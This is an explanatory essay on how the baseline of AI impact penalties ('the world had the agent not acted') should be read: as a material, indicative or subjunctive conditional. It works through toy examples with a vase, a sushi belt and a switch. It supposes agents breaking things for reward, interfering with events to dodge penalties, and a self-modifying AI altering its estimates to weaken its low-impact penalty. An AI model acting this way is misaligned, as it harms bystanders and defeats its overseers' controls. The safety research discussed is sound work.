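# Counterfactual baselines in AI impact penalties: what "the world had the agent not acted" means

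## What is an impact penalty, and how can "if the agent had not acted" be read?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward or utility based on how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are damage the agent does while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't account for that damage. The penalty compares the actual world with a baseline, which in many proposals is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. That description is a conditional, an "if" statement. Logic textbooks define one meaning of "if", and everyday English has at least two others. A designer has to turn the description into a calculation, and it is not obvious which meaning the calculation follows.

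### Why designers penalise impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be confident of listing every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

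Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising "change to the environment" in general as one remedy. This assumes that the environment is already in fairly good shape by human standards, so that a change the designer did not ask for is more likely to be bad than good. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward a designer has in mind into a part about the task, which is relatively easy to write down, and a part about how to treat the surroundings, which is not. They regard a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the second part. It is coarse because some changes are harmless or even welcome.

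Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty a general form. At each time step *t* the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time *t*, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary reward for the task. $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline state. The scaling parameter β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

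To see how β works, suppose that reaching the far side of the room adds 10 to the agent's score and each step subtracts 1. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 6. Without a penalty, the straight path scores 6 and the detour 4, so the agent breaks the vase. Now let *d* be 1 if the vase is broken in the actual state and whole in the baseline, and apply the penalty once. The straight path then scores 6 − β, which is worse than the detour whenever β is above 2. Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase example with one in which the agent must break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette adds 10 to the score and the broken eggs also count as a deviation of 1, the agent still makes the omelette as long as β is below 10. Any β between 2 and 10 therefore protects the vase and permits the omelette, whereas a flat prohibition on irreversible change would protect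 the vase but rule out the omelette.

Other proposals have much the same structure but use different letters. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as *U = u − μR*, where *u* is the active goal, *R* the penalty and μ the scale. The proposals differ more in how they measure deviation. Krakovna and colleagues measure how much harder it has become, on average, to reach the possible states of the environment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at how well the agent could still pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which may be chosen at random. For each auxiliary reward, they take the absolute difference between the total the agent could expect after its action and the total it could expect after doing nothing, then add up these differences. All these measures need a comparison case, which is what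 "if the agent had not acted" describes.

### The null action and the baseline

The simplest baseline requires no counterfactual, because the designer compares the present state with the agent's starting state. But the world also changes without the agent's help, and an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state has an incentive to prevent those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish, yet under this penalty it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, and the agent would be penalised for it despite having no part in it.

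Designers therefore want a baseline that already includes whatever would have happened anyway. To define it, they use a null action, often written *noop* or ∅, which stands for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent's available actions include one. A null action is easy to define in a simulated grid but takes some thought for a physical robot. Amodei and colleagues suggest having the robot stand in place without moving any motors, but point out that suddenly stopping is "anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box.

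An agent's absence differs slightly from its inactivity. Lindner and colleagues note that an idle agent can still influence its surroundings by being there, as a robot parked in a corridor does. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI system was never turned on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also use absence as their baseline. They add to their model of the environment a separate set of transition probabilities for the case where nobody deploys the agent, and they define baseline value as the value attained in that case. Baseline value is a standard for judging performance rather than a penalty, but it requires the same comparison. An agent that breaks a vase and achieves nothing else falls below the baseline value, though not catastrophically.

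A contract can define the null action for a software agent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that can alter financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and the like, and prices each action by comparing it with a null action. The parties agree on the null action in advance, so that an operator cannot see the charge first and then choose the null action that makes it smallest.

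However inaction is defined, the baseline is what the world would be like had the agent not acted. In some baselines the agent is inactive from the start, and in others only at the last step, a difference that matters later. Turner and colleagues describe the baseline as "the state which would have resulted had the agent never acted". Marklund and colleagues refer to the value attained "if no agent is deployed". Armstrong and Levinstein use a probability distribution over worlds conditional on the AI system not having come on, and remark in a footnote that a subjunctive or counterfactual supposition might be preferable for some purposes. Whether these descriptions all pick out the same thing depends on what "if" means in each.

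### The "if" of logic textbooks

In a conditional such as "If Mary didn't cook the dinner, Tom cooked it", the clause after "if" is the antecedent (*A*) and the other clause is the consequent (*B*). On the simplest theory, whether the conditional is true depends only on whether *A* and *B* are true. Logicians call a conditional understood this way a material conditional and write it *A ⊃ B*.

| *A* | *B* | *A ⊃ B* |
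|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The material conditional is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent false. It amounts to "either not *A*, or *B*". An example helps justify the two lower rows, where the antecedent is false, which look odd at first. Someone says of a hidden figure, "If it's a square, it has four sides." This is true whatever the figure is. If it is a rectangle that is not a square, the antecedent is false and the consequent true, and if it is a triangle, both are false. So a conditional can be true in each of those rows, and if the truth of the parts settles the truth of the whole, it must always be true there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) traces the theory's place in modern logic to Gottlob Frege's work of 1879 and accepts that it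 works well enough in mathematics.

The truth table works less well for ordinary facts. The encyclopedia gives the example of a warning, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", to someone who then leaves the wire alone. Most people would judge the warning by whether the wire was live and whether the person was insulated. Under the table, the warning is true because its antecedent is false, and "If you touch that wire, you will not get an electric shock" is true for the same reason. Philosophers call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its antecedent is false or impossible, whatever its consequent. The same problem arises for an agent that has acted, because the antecedent "the agent did nothing" is false.

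### Two kinds of "if" in English

The philosopher Ernest Adams argued in 1970 that English has two sorts of conditional which behave differently. The example that everyone now uses is about the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, while "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a subjunctive one.

A person can consistently accept the indicative and reject the subjunctive. We know that somebody killed Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald in fact didn't do it, we keep that knowledge and revise our belief about who did, so someone else must have. This holds even for a person who is nearly certain of Oswald's guilt. For the subjunctive, we imagine that Oswald had not fired and consider how events would have gone from there. We no longer hold Kennedy's death fixed, because it resulted from the act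 we have imagined away. Unless a second assassin was ready, nobody would have killed Kennedy that day. Someone convinced of a large conspiracy might accept both conditionals, but someone who thinks Oswald acted alone should accept only the indicative.

Bradley, in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, describes the difference as two ways of supposing. In matter-of-fact supposition, a person treats the antecedent as information about the actual world. In contrary-to-fact supposition, the person sets aside what they know and supposes the antecedent. In both, the person then considers how strongly to believe the consequent. The truth table does not distinguish between the two. Philosophers who defend it offer it as an account of indicatives, and even for these it gives strange results. For example, if Oswald did kill Kennedy, then "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, nobody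 did" is true.

Adams's original sentences differed slightly from the familiar pair, and reports of them vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives the consequents as Kennedy "would be alive today" and "is alive today", while Rott (2016), in *If Oswald had not killed Kennedy*, gives them as "no one else would have" and "no one else did". In both reports, Adams approved of the subjunctive and rejected the indicative, the reverse of the verdicts on the modern pair, but the lesson is the same. He called the sentences justified or unjustified rather than true or false because he denied that conditionals have truth values. He proposed instead that an indicative is acceptable to the degree that its consequent is probable given its antecedent, a view now known as Adams's thesis. Theories of the subjunctive are usually based instead on models of cause and effect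 or on possible worlds that resemble the actual one.

The vase example yields a similar pair of sentences. Suppose someone enters the room after the robot has finished and finds the vase in pieces. They can safely say, "If the robot didn't break it, something else did." But they can safely say, "If the robot hadn't broken it, something else would have," only if there was another threat to the vase, such as a cat on the shelf. An impact penalty is meant to count the broken vase against the robot, so it is useful to know which of the two suppositions its baseline involves.

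The grammar of a definition gives little help in deciding how to read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows that indicative conditionals sound odd alongside an explicit denial of their antecedents. It contrasts "Bob never danced; if Bob danced, Leland danced", which is odd, with "Bob never danced; if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced", which is fine. Anyone describing the baseline of an agent that has already acted will therefore tend to write "had it done nothing", whatever the formula computes. An agent choosing its next action can still do nothing, so the natural phrase is "if I do nothing, the vase will stay whole". Philosophers disagree about whether such forward-looking "will" sentences are indicatives or subjunctives.

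A subjunctive can also have a true antecedent. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor examining a sick man might say, "If Jones had taken arsenic, his symptoms would have been just what we see," and may well be offering this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. So "subjunctive" and "contrary to fact" are not synonyms, even though philosophers commonly call all subjunctives counterfactuals. Similarly, when the agent's latest action is the null action, "had the agent done nothing at this step" has a true antecedent, and a baseline that supposes inaction at that step alone matches what the agent did. Turner and colleagues designed their baseline so that doing nothing incurs no penalty.

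So "if the agent had not acted" has material, indicative and subjunctive readings. Does the choice of reading change the agent's penalty, and if so, in which situations? Is vacuous truth a defect of the baselines that researchers have proposed, or only of one way of writing them in logic?

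## What happens if the baseline is a material conditional?

Suppose a designer reads "if the agent had not acted" as a material conditional. Let *N* be the sentence "the agent does nothing", *S* the state of the environment at the moment of comparison, and *s* any particular state. Then *s* is the baseline state if *N ⊃ (S = s)* is true. For a robot in a room with a vase that nothing else threatens, the designer would expect "*N* ⊃ the vase is whole" to be true and "*N* ⊃ the vase is broken" to be false.

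### How the baseline disappears

Now the robot takes the straight path across the room and breaks the vase. *N* is false, so "*N* ⊃ the vase is whole" is vacuously true. But so is "*N* ⊃ the vase is broken", and so is "*N* ⊃ the vase is on the moon". The argument applies to any state:

1. The agent has acted, so *N* is false.
2. *A ⊃ B* is true whenever *A* is false.
3. Therefore *N ⊃ (S = s)* is true for every state *s*.
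4. The deviation measure needs one baseline state, or one probability distribution over states, and the definition doesn't pick one out.

The conditionals in step 3 don't contradict each other, even though the vase can't be both whole and broken. Together they imply only that *N* is false, which we already knew.

If the agent has done nothing, *N* is true, and *N ⊃ (S = s)* is true only when *s* is the actual state. The baseline is then the actual state, and the penalty is correctly zero. So the definition gives the right answer only when there is nothing to penalise. For an inaction baseline, *N* means that the agent has done nothing since the start, so a single action makes *N* false permanently, and the definition fails from then on. For a stepwise inaction baseline, *N* means only that the agent did nothing at the last step, so the definition works again whenever the agent idles for a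 step.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point about counterfactuals in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. His example was a piece of butter that someone had eaten the day before and that nobody had ever heated. We want to say that it would have melted if someone had heated it to 150°F. Read as a material conditional, that claim is true, but so is the claim that it would not have melted. Goodman wrote that on this reading "all counterfactuals are of course true, since their antecedents are false". He concluded that people must mean something else by them, and that the problem is to say when a counterfactual holds and its opposite fails. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post, quotes the passage while discussing how an agent can evaluate actions it won't take, and proposes using a model of causes and effects.

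This objection is a reconstruction of what a critic could say. Nobody seems to have raised it against impact penalties by name, though an earlier statement of it may exist. The wording of the proposals clearly leaves room for it. Krakovna and colleagues define the inaction baseline as "a counterfactual state of the environment if the agent had done nothing", and Lindner and colleagues describe a baseline as a "safe" counterfactual. But the baselines in published penalties come from conditional probabilities or from a model of the environment run with the null action, not from a truth table. The objection applies to a designer who translates the English description into elementary logic with ⊃ for "if".

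### Choosing among the permitted states

Such a designer might try to keep the material conditional and add a rule for choosing a baseline. One rule is to compare the actual state with the nearest permitted state, where a state *s* is permitted if *N ⊃ (S = s)* is true. Once the agent has acted, every state is permitted, including the actual one. The nearest permitted state is then the actual state itself, so the penalty is zero for every action. In the earlier example, the robot scores 6 for the straight path and 4 for the detour whatever the value of β, so it takes the straight path and breaks the vase.

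A more cautious designer might use the farthest permitted state. For an agent that has acted and reached state *s*, the penalty becomes

$$\beta \cdot \max_{s'} d(s;\, s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the whole state space. This depends on where the agent ended up and how far away the most distant state is. It doesn't depend on what inaction would have led to. Let *d* be 1 if the condition of the vase differs between the two states and 0 if it is the same. Whatever the robot does, some permitted state has the vase in the opposite condition, so the straight path scores 6 − β and the detour 4 − β. Standing still keeps *N* true and incurs no penalty; say it scores 0. If β is below 6, the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase, and if β is above 6, it stays where it is. No value of β makes the detour the best option. If the baseline were the whole vase that an idle robot would have left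 behind, any β above 2 would do so.

A one-sided measure can hide this failure. Suppose *d* is 1 only when the vase is actually broken and is whole in the baseline. The farthest permitted state has a whole vase, so the penalty is β if the vase is broken and zero if it is intact, which looks right. But the robot also gets the penalty if it takes the detour and a cat knocks the vase over, even if the cat would have done so anyway. This gives the robot a reason to interfere with the cat, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant had a reason to take the dish off the belt. The one-sided measure already counts broken vases as bad, and the baseline adds no information about who or what broke this one.

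With a graded measure, the farthest-state rule creates a new incentive. Suppose the state is a room temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, *d* is the difference in degrees, and the room would stay at 18 if the agent did nothing. An agent that does its work and leaves the room at 18 is penalized for a distance of 22, because the farthest state is 40. If it warms the room to 20, the distance falls to 20. The penalty is always lowest at 20 degrees, no matter how warm the room would otherwise have been. The penalty is also lowest at 20 if the rule uses the average distance to all permitted states, with equal weight on each temperature.

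Changing the rule again won't help. A rule of this sort has only two inputs, the actual state and the set of permitted states. Once the agent has acted, every state is permitted, whether or not the vase would have survived. To distinguish these cases, the designer has to add something else, such as a model of how the room develops when the robot is idle. That model then supplies the baseline, and the material conditional is redundant.

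### The same problem with probabilities

Perhaps the designer doesn't need the conditional to be true or false and can ask how probable it is. Suppose the agent does nothing with probability 0.02. Suppose also that if it does nothing, the vase still breaks with probability 0.1, because of the cat. The conditional *N ⊃ broken* is false only if the agent does nothing and the vase stays intact, so

$$P(N \supset \text{broken}) = 1 - P(N)\,P(\text{intact} \mid N) = 1 - 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.982$$

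$$P(N \supset \text{intact}) = 1 - P(N)\,P(\text{broken} \mid N) = 1 - 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.998$$

Both claims look nearly certain, although an intact vase is nine times as likely as a broken one if the agent does nothing. Their probabilities add up to 1.98, so they can't serve as a probability distribution over baseline states. Dividing each by 1.98 gives 0.496 for broken and 0.504 for intact. Under the one-sided measure, the expected penalty for a robot that broke the vase would then be about half of β instead of the correct 0.9β. With more states, the rescaled probabilities approach the equal shares of the averaging rule as *P(N)* falls towards zero.

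*Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?* (Edgington, 1986) uses this to argue against the truth table as an account of ordinary indicatives. If one statement entails another, it is irrational to be more confident of the first than of the second. The negation of *A* entails *A ⊃ B* for any *B*. So someone who is 90% sure that the Labour Party will lose an election must be at least 90% sure of every material conditional that begins with Labour winning, including "if Labour wins, it will dismantle the National Health Service". Yet people who are that sure Labour will lose reject such conditionals without being confused. For the agent above, the minimum confidence is 98% for every claim about what happens if the agent does nothing.

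Edgington, following Adams, instead measures confidence in a conditional by the conditional probability. This can differ from the probability of the material conditional even in simple cases. If a fair die lands on an even number, the chance that it lands on six is one in three, but the material conditional "even ⊃ six" has a probability of two in three, because it is also true when the die lands on one, three or five. Edgington also points out that the probability of a material conditional about a coin toss rises as the toss becomes less likely, whereas the probability of heads given a toss stays at one half.

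### Before and after the choice

The vase example behaves the same way. The table holds the probability of breakage given inaction at 0.1 and varies only the probability that the agent does nothing. In the last row, that conditional probability is undefined as a ratio, but the material conditionals still have probabilities.

| *P(N)* | *P(N ⊃ broken)* | *P(N ⊃ intact)* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
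| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the two columns is always 0.8 times *P(N)*. As long as the agent might not have acted, the material conditional with an intact vase is therefore more probable than the one with a broken vase. Once it is certain that the agent acted, *P(N)* is zero and the two conditionals are equally probable.

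The main argument for the truth table draws on cases in which the antecedent is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bag with two balls, *x* and *y*. If all you know is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if *x* isn't red, *y* is. Similarly, a designer who has shut the cat out may know that "the robot is idle and the vase breaks" won't happen, without knowing whether the robot will move. The designer can conclude *N ⊃ intact* but not *N ⊃ broken*, because the robot may stay idle and the vase stay intact. They can therefore identify a baseline state. Once they learn that the robot has moved, *N* is false, and both conditionals follow from that fact alone.

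Evaluating the conditionals before the robot acts doesn't help if the definition of the baseline refers to their truth. If the robot was going to move, *N ⊃ broken* was already true, although nobody could know it yet. Evaluating them early can help if the definition refers to what someone could know or prove at that time. Some theoretical agents do choose by searching for proofs of material conditionals about their own actions, though this approach has its own difficulties.

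The problem remains even though an agent calculates penalties while planning, before it has done anything. The penalty for the straight path is calculated for the case where the robot takes that path, and in that case *N* is false. *N* is true only in the case where the robot takes the null action, whose penalty is zero anyway.

### Defences of the material conditional

Philosophers who accept the truth table have various explanations of why it seems wrong to call a conditional true just because its antecedent is false. H. P. Grice's explanation is based on how people converse. If someone who is sure that John is in the bar says, "If he's not in the bar, he's in the library," Grice considers the statement true but misleading, because the speaker could have been more informative by saying that John is in the bar. By the same reasoning, "if the robot did nothing, the vase broke" is true but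 misleading when we know that the robot moved.

Edgington replies that the problem affects what people believe as well as what they say. An honest person answering an opinion poll can agree that Labour won't win and still reject the conditional about the health service. The pollster only wants the person's opinions, so the person has no reason to worry about misleading anyone. Grice's defence helps an impact penalty even less. If the formula treats every true conditional about inaction as a description of the baseline, the misleading ones affect the agent's score as much as the others.

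The truth table does fit some uses of "if". Silva (2023), in *Why Extensional Evidence Matters*, discusses several of Grice's examples, including a version of bridge in which players agree that a bid of five no trumps means "If I have a red king, I also have a black king." The bid rules out one combination of cards for players who can't see the bidder's hand, just as *N ⊃ intact* ruled out one combination for the designer who didn't know what the robot would do. Silva goes further and argues that the truth values of the parts always outweigh evidence of a connection between them. This rule would fail badly as a way of finding a baseline, because the fact that the robot moved and the vase broke would conclusively establish that if the robot did nothing, the vase broke.

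*On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (Jackson, 1979) rejects Grice's explanation but keeps the truth table. People readily assert that if the sun goes out of existence in ten minutes, the earth will go dark in about eighteen. They would not assert that if the sun goes out of existence, the earth will stay light, even though the sun is so unlikely to vanish that both material conditionals are almost certainly true. Jackson's explanation is that "if" signals that the material conditional is robust, meaning that the speaker would still accept it on learning that its antecedent is true. He illustrates this with a story from David Lewis, in which a forager who wants a delicious and perfectly safe mushroom tells a companion, "You won't eat that one and live." The companion leaves it alone, which makes the statement true. The statement is still a dirty trick, because the forager would have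 given it up if the companion had eaten the mushroom.

Robustness separates the two claims about the vase. If we learned that the agent did nothing, our confidence in *N ⊃ broken* would fall from 0.982 to 0.1, but our confidence in *N ⊃ intact* would fall only from 0.998 to 0.9. These lower figures are the conditional probabilities, because *P(A ⊃ B | A)* equals *P(B | A)*. Jackson counts this as a strength, since it explains why Adams's thesis fits what people are willing to assert. A designer, however, can get all the useful information from the conditional probability. Robustness affects only whether a conditional is fit to assert. On Jackson's account *N ⊃ broken* is still true, so a baseline defined by truth is still vacuous.

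*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026) comes closer to justifying the baseline. It distinguishes truth in a theory from truth in a model, where a model fixes the facts of one particular situation. Gheorghiu uses Carl Hempel's example, "If the barometer needle falls, then there will be a storm." People accept this conditional because it follows from a theory of the weather, written *Γ ⊢ A ⊃ B*, not because the antecedent is false on a day when the needle is steady. The theory doesn't include today's readings. Gheorghiu argues that material conditionals seem absurd when people judge a general statement by the facts of a single occasion.

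This suggests a workable definition. Let *Γ* describe how the room started and how things in it behave, with no record of what the robot did. If nothing else threatens the vase, *N ⊃ intact* follows from *Γ* and *N ⊃ broken* doesn't, even after the robot has moved. But someone has to decide which facts belong in *Γ*. It must leave out the robot's movement and the fact that the vase is now broken, but include the absence of a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Goodman's problem. When we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that it was dry and that there was oxygen, but not that it stayed unlit. Goodman found it hard to say which facts to keep without relying on other counterfactuals.

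### Whether any defence covers subjunctives

Gheorghiu's defence covers only lawlike indicatives, not subjunctives. These indicatives mean roughly "*B* whenever *A*" and describe two things occurring together. A falling barometer and a storm occur together because low pressure produces both, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. An impact penalty is meant to penalise the agent for what depends on its actions, and Gheorghiu assigns that kind of dependence to subjunctives. Jackson also treats subjunctives separately and gives them their own symbol. Edgington (2008) notes that anyone who defends the truth table for indicatives has to treat subjunctives as different and logically stronger, as Jackson and Lewis both do.

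Timothy Williamson's defence covers both indicatives and subjunctives. According to *Suppose and Tell*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of that name, he treats indicatives as material conditionals and subjunctives as strict ones. A strict conditional is true if the material conditional holds in every possible world that is relevant in the context. The robot's movement in the actual world is then not enough to make every claim about the idle robot true, because the relevant worlds can include some in which it stood still. "Broken" describes the baseline only if the vase is broken in all of those worlds. If the robot isn't idle in any relevant world, every claim about the idle robot is vacuously true again.

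When outcomes depend on chance, a strict conditional can leave no state as the baseline, which is the opposite of the material conditional's problem of permitting every state. If the cat breaks the vase one time in ten, the vase is broken in some of the relevant worlds with an idle robot and whole in others, so it is false that the vase would have been broken and also false that it would have been whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with a fair coin that nobody flips. Most people would put the chance that it would have landed heads if flipped at 50%, but a strict conditional makes it zero, because landing heads is not necessary. A designer who wants a baseline with a 0.1 chance of a broken vase and a 0.9 chance of a whole one needs a conditional that preserves those probabilities.

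## What does a baseline built on indicative conditionals compare?

Under Adams's thesis, an indicative baseline is a probability distribution over states, *P(S = s | N)*. Armstrong and Levinstein built an impact penalty on conditional probabilities like these, which required them to ensure that the AI system had some chance of staying off.

### From the Ramsey test to Adams's thesis

The idea behind the thesis comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929 he considered two people who argue about whether *q* will happen if *p* does, when neither is sure about *p*. He described them as "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then settling how strongly to believe *q*. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Adams's theory as its most fruitful development, because Adams allowed for degrees of belief:

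$$P(\text{if } A, B) = P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)}, \quad \text{provided } P(A) > 0$$

The vase example has three possibilities: the robot is idle and the vase is whole (with probability 0.018), the robot is idle and the vase is broken (0.002), or the robot moves (0.98). To suppose that the robot was idle, we discard the 0.98 and scale up the other two numbers until they add up to 1. This gives 0.9 for a whole vase and 0.1 for a broken one. The 0.98 inflated the probabilities of both material conditionals, but it has no effect here.

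Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, treat this discarding and rescaling as the core of conditional probability, and the ratio formula as a consequence of it. They defend Adams's thesis partly on experimental evidence that people's judgements of conditionals generally match the conditional probability. They attribute the exceptions to mistakes in reasoning about probability.

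### Lewis's triviality result

David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, "If *A*, *C*" can't express a proposition, *A → C*, whose probability of being true is *P(C|A)*. This rules out explaining Adams's thesis by treating conditionals as ordinary statements, except in those cases. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) extended the proof, and a simple case of it takes only a few lines.

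Suppose *P(A → C) = P(C|A)* holds for every credence function *P*, meaning every probability assignment that could represent someone's beliefs. Choose a *P* that gives both *A ∧ C* and *A ∧ ¬C* positive probability.

1. By the ordinary laws of probability, *P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) P(C) + P(A → C | ¬C) P(¬C)*.
2. Someone who learns *C* has a new credence function, *P(·|C)*. The supposition applies to this function too, so *P(A → C | C) = P(C | A ∧ C) = 1*.
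3. For someone who learns *¬C* instead, *P(A → C | ¬C) = P(C | A ∧ ¬C) = 0*.
4. Putting these values into step 1 gives *P(A → C) = P(C)*.
5. But we supposed that *P(A → C) = P(C|A)*, so *P(C|A) = P(C)*.

The supposition therefore implies that *A* never makes *C* more or less likely. If *A* is "the robot did nothing" and *C* is "the vase is whole", the vase is exactly as likely to be whole whether or not the robot moves, so any penalty that compared the two cases would be zero. Only very simple credence functions avoid the contradiction, because they can't assign positive probability to more than two incompatible propositions.

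Ciardelli and Ommundsen show where the arithmetic fails, using a fair die that has landed out of sight. A roll of one, two or three counts as "low". The conditional "if it was low, it was a two" seems to have a probability of 1/3. Learning that the number was even makes the conditional certain, because two is the only low even number, while learning that it was odd reduces the conditional's probability to 0. Even and odd are equally likely, so an ordinary proposition that behaved like this would have a probability of 1/2, not 1/3.

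One could resist the proof by denying that people's beliefs change as steps 2 and 3 require. A person's total evidence is usually quite specific, so perhaps nobody could learn just *C* in one case and just its negation in another. Perhaps a reasonable person also never becomes completely certain of the evidence. Lewis answers the first objection with a proof that requires only a finite set of possible pieces of evidence, and the second with a proof that allows evidence to raise a proposition's probability to less than 1.

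Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the result. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, like Adams, keep the thesis and deny that these conditionals express propositions. Lewis kept the truth-table account of indicatives and adopted Jackson's account of when people assert them, in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, the paper that contains the original proof.

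Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, discusses another option, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti. A conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false, and a conditional's probability is the chance that it is true given that it is true or false. These probabilities break some of the standard laws, so Lewis's proof doesn't apply to them. On this view, once the robot has moved, "if the robot did nothing, the vase broke" is neither true nor false, rather than vacuously true. The same holds for every other conditional about what happened if the robot did nothing, so a designer who defined the baseline by true conditionals would have no baseline state, instead of having every state as the baseline.

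### What the result costs an impact penalty

The triviality result costs an impact penalty very little, because the penalty doesn't need a true sentence about inaction. A designer can average the deviation over the conditional distribution:

$$\beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid N)\, d(s;\, s')$$

With the one-sided measure, a robot that has broken the vase loses β(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.9β, which the material conditional did not give. No term in the sum is the probability that a conditional is true. Lewis's result rules out a proposition whose probability always equals *P(C|A)*, but it does not rule out the conditional distribution used here.

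The designer does have to accept that the penalty depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their proposal. The AI calculates their penalty with its own probability estimates, so the penalty is not a utility function, and an AI that can modify itself might change how it makes those estimates. They mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its successors were too, but don't find it fully reassuring.

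Some critics also object to Adams's thesis as an account of English. Hájek (2012), in *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, says it is unclear what the thesis is, since Adams's early version was about how assertable a conditional is and his later work was about its probability. Hájek's main argument compares how many values conditional and unconditional probabilities can take. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Every proposition about them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But given that the state is one of the first two, the probability that it is the first is 1/2, and no proposition has that probability. Hájek proved that whenever a probability function takes only finitely many values, there are more distinct conditional probabilities than unconditional ones. If assertability matched conditional probability everywhere, it would therefore have finer gradations than probability,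 and Hájek thinks the opposite is more plausible.

This is a reason to be careful about calling the baseline "what the indicative means", but it doesn't affect the calculation. The probability of a broken vase given inaction is 0.1 whether or not English speakers use "if" to report it.

### A switch that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. Probabilities conditional on that event are defined only if the AI is not certain to turn on. So they suggest sending the "on" signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. *X* is the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and *¬X* is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given *X* is not too different from the world given *¬X*.

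The designers want to use the AI, so they make *P(X)* almost 1. This doesn't distort the baseline, because *P(·|¬X)* depends only on the relative probabilities of outcomes within *¬X*. If the cat breaks the vase one time in ten when the robot is off, *P(broken|¬X)* is 0.1 whether the signal fails one time in fifty or one time in a billion.

Comparing the probability of each possible world given *X* with its probability given *¬X* fails as a measure of impact, because every fully described world either contains the running AI or doesn't. Each world therefore has zero probability under one of the two conditions, and even a harmless AI appears to have changed everything.

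Armstrong and Levinstein respond by coarse-graining the worlds. They choose a large number of variables, perhaps billions, and treat two worlds as equivalent if every variable has the same value in both, ignoring any other differences. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables should be so diverse that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control.

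Nobody has to measure the variables, since they only sort worlds into groups and the AI estimates the probabilities. But the designers must leave out any variable too closely tied to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which would show whether it was on. The whole county's electricity consumption might not show this.

### The penalty formula

Let $V_w$ be the list of values that the chosen variables take in world *w*. One of the penalties that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is

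$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

*R* is the largest change that the AI being on makes to the probability of any one list of values. Suppose the only variable is the condition of the vase. If the robot takes the straight path, *P(broken|X)* is 1 and *P(broken|¬X)* is 0.1, so *R* is 0.9. If it takes the detour and leaves the cat alone, the vase breaks one time in ten with or without the robot, so *R* is 0. The straight path scores 6 − 0.9μ and the detour scores 4, so the robot takes the detour if μ is above about 2.2.

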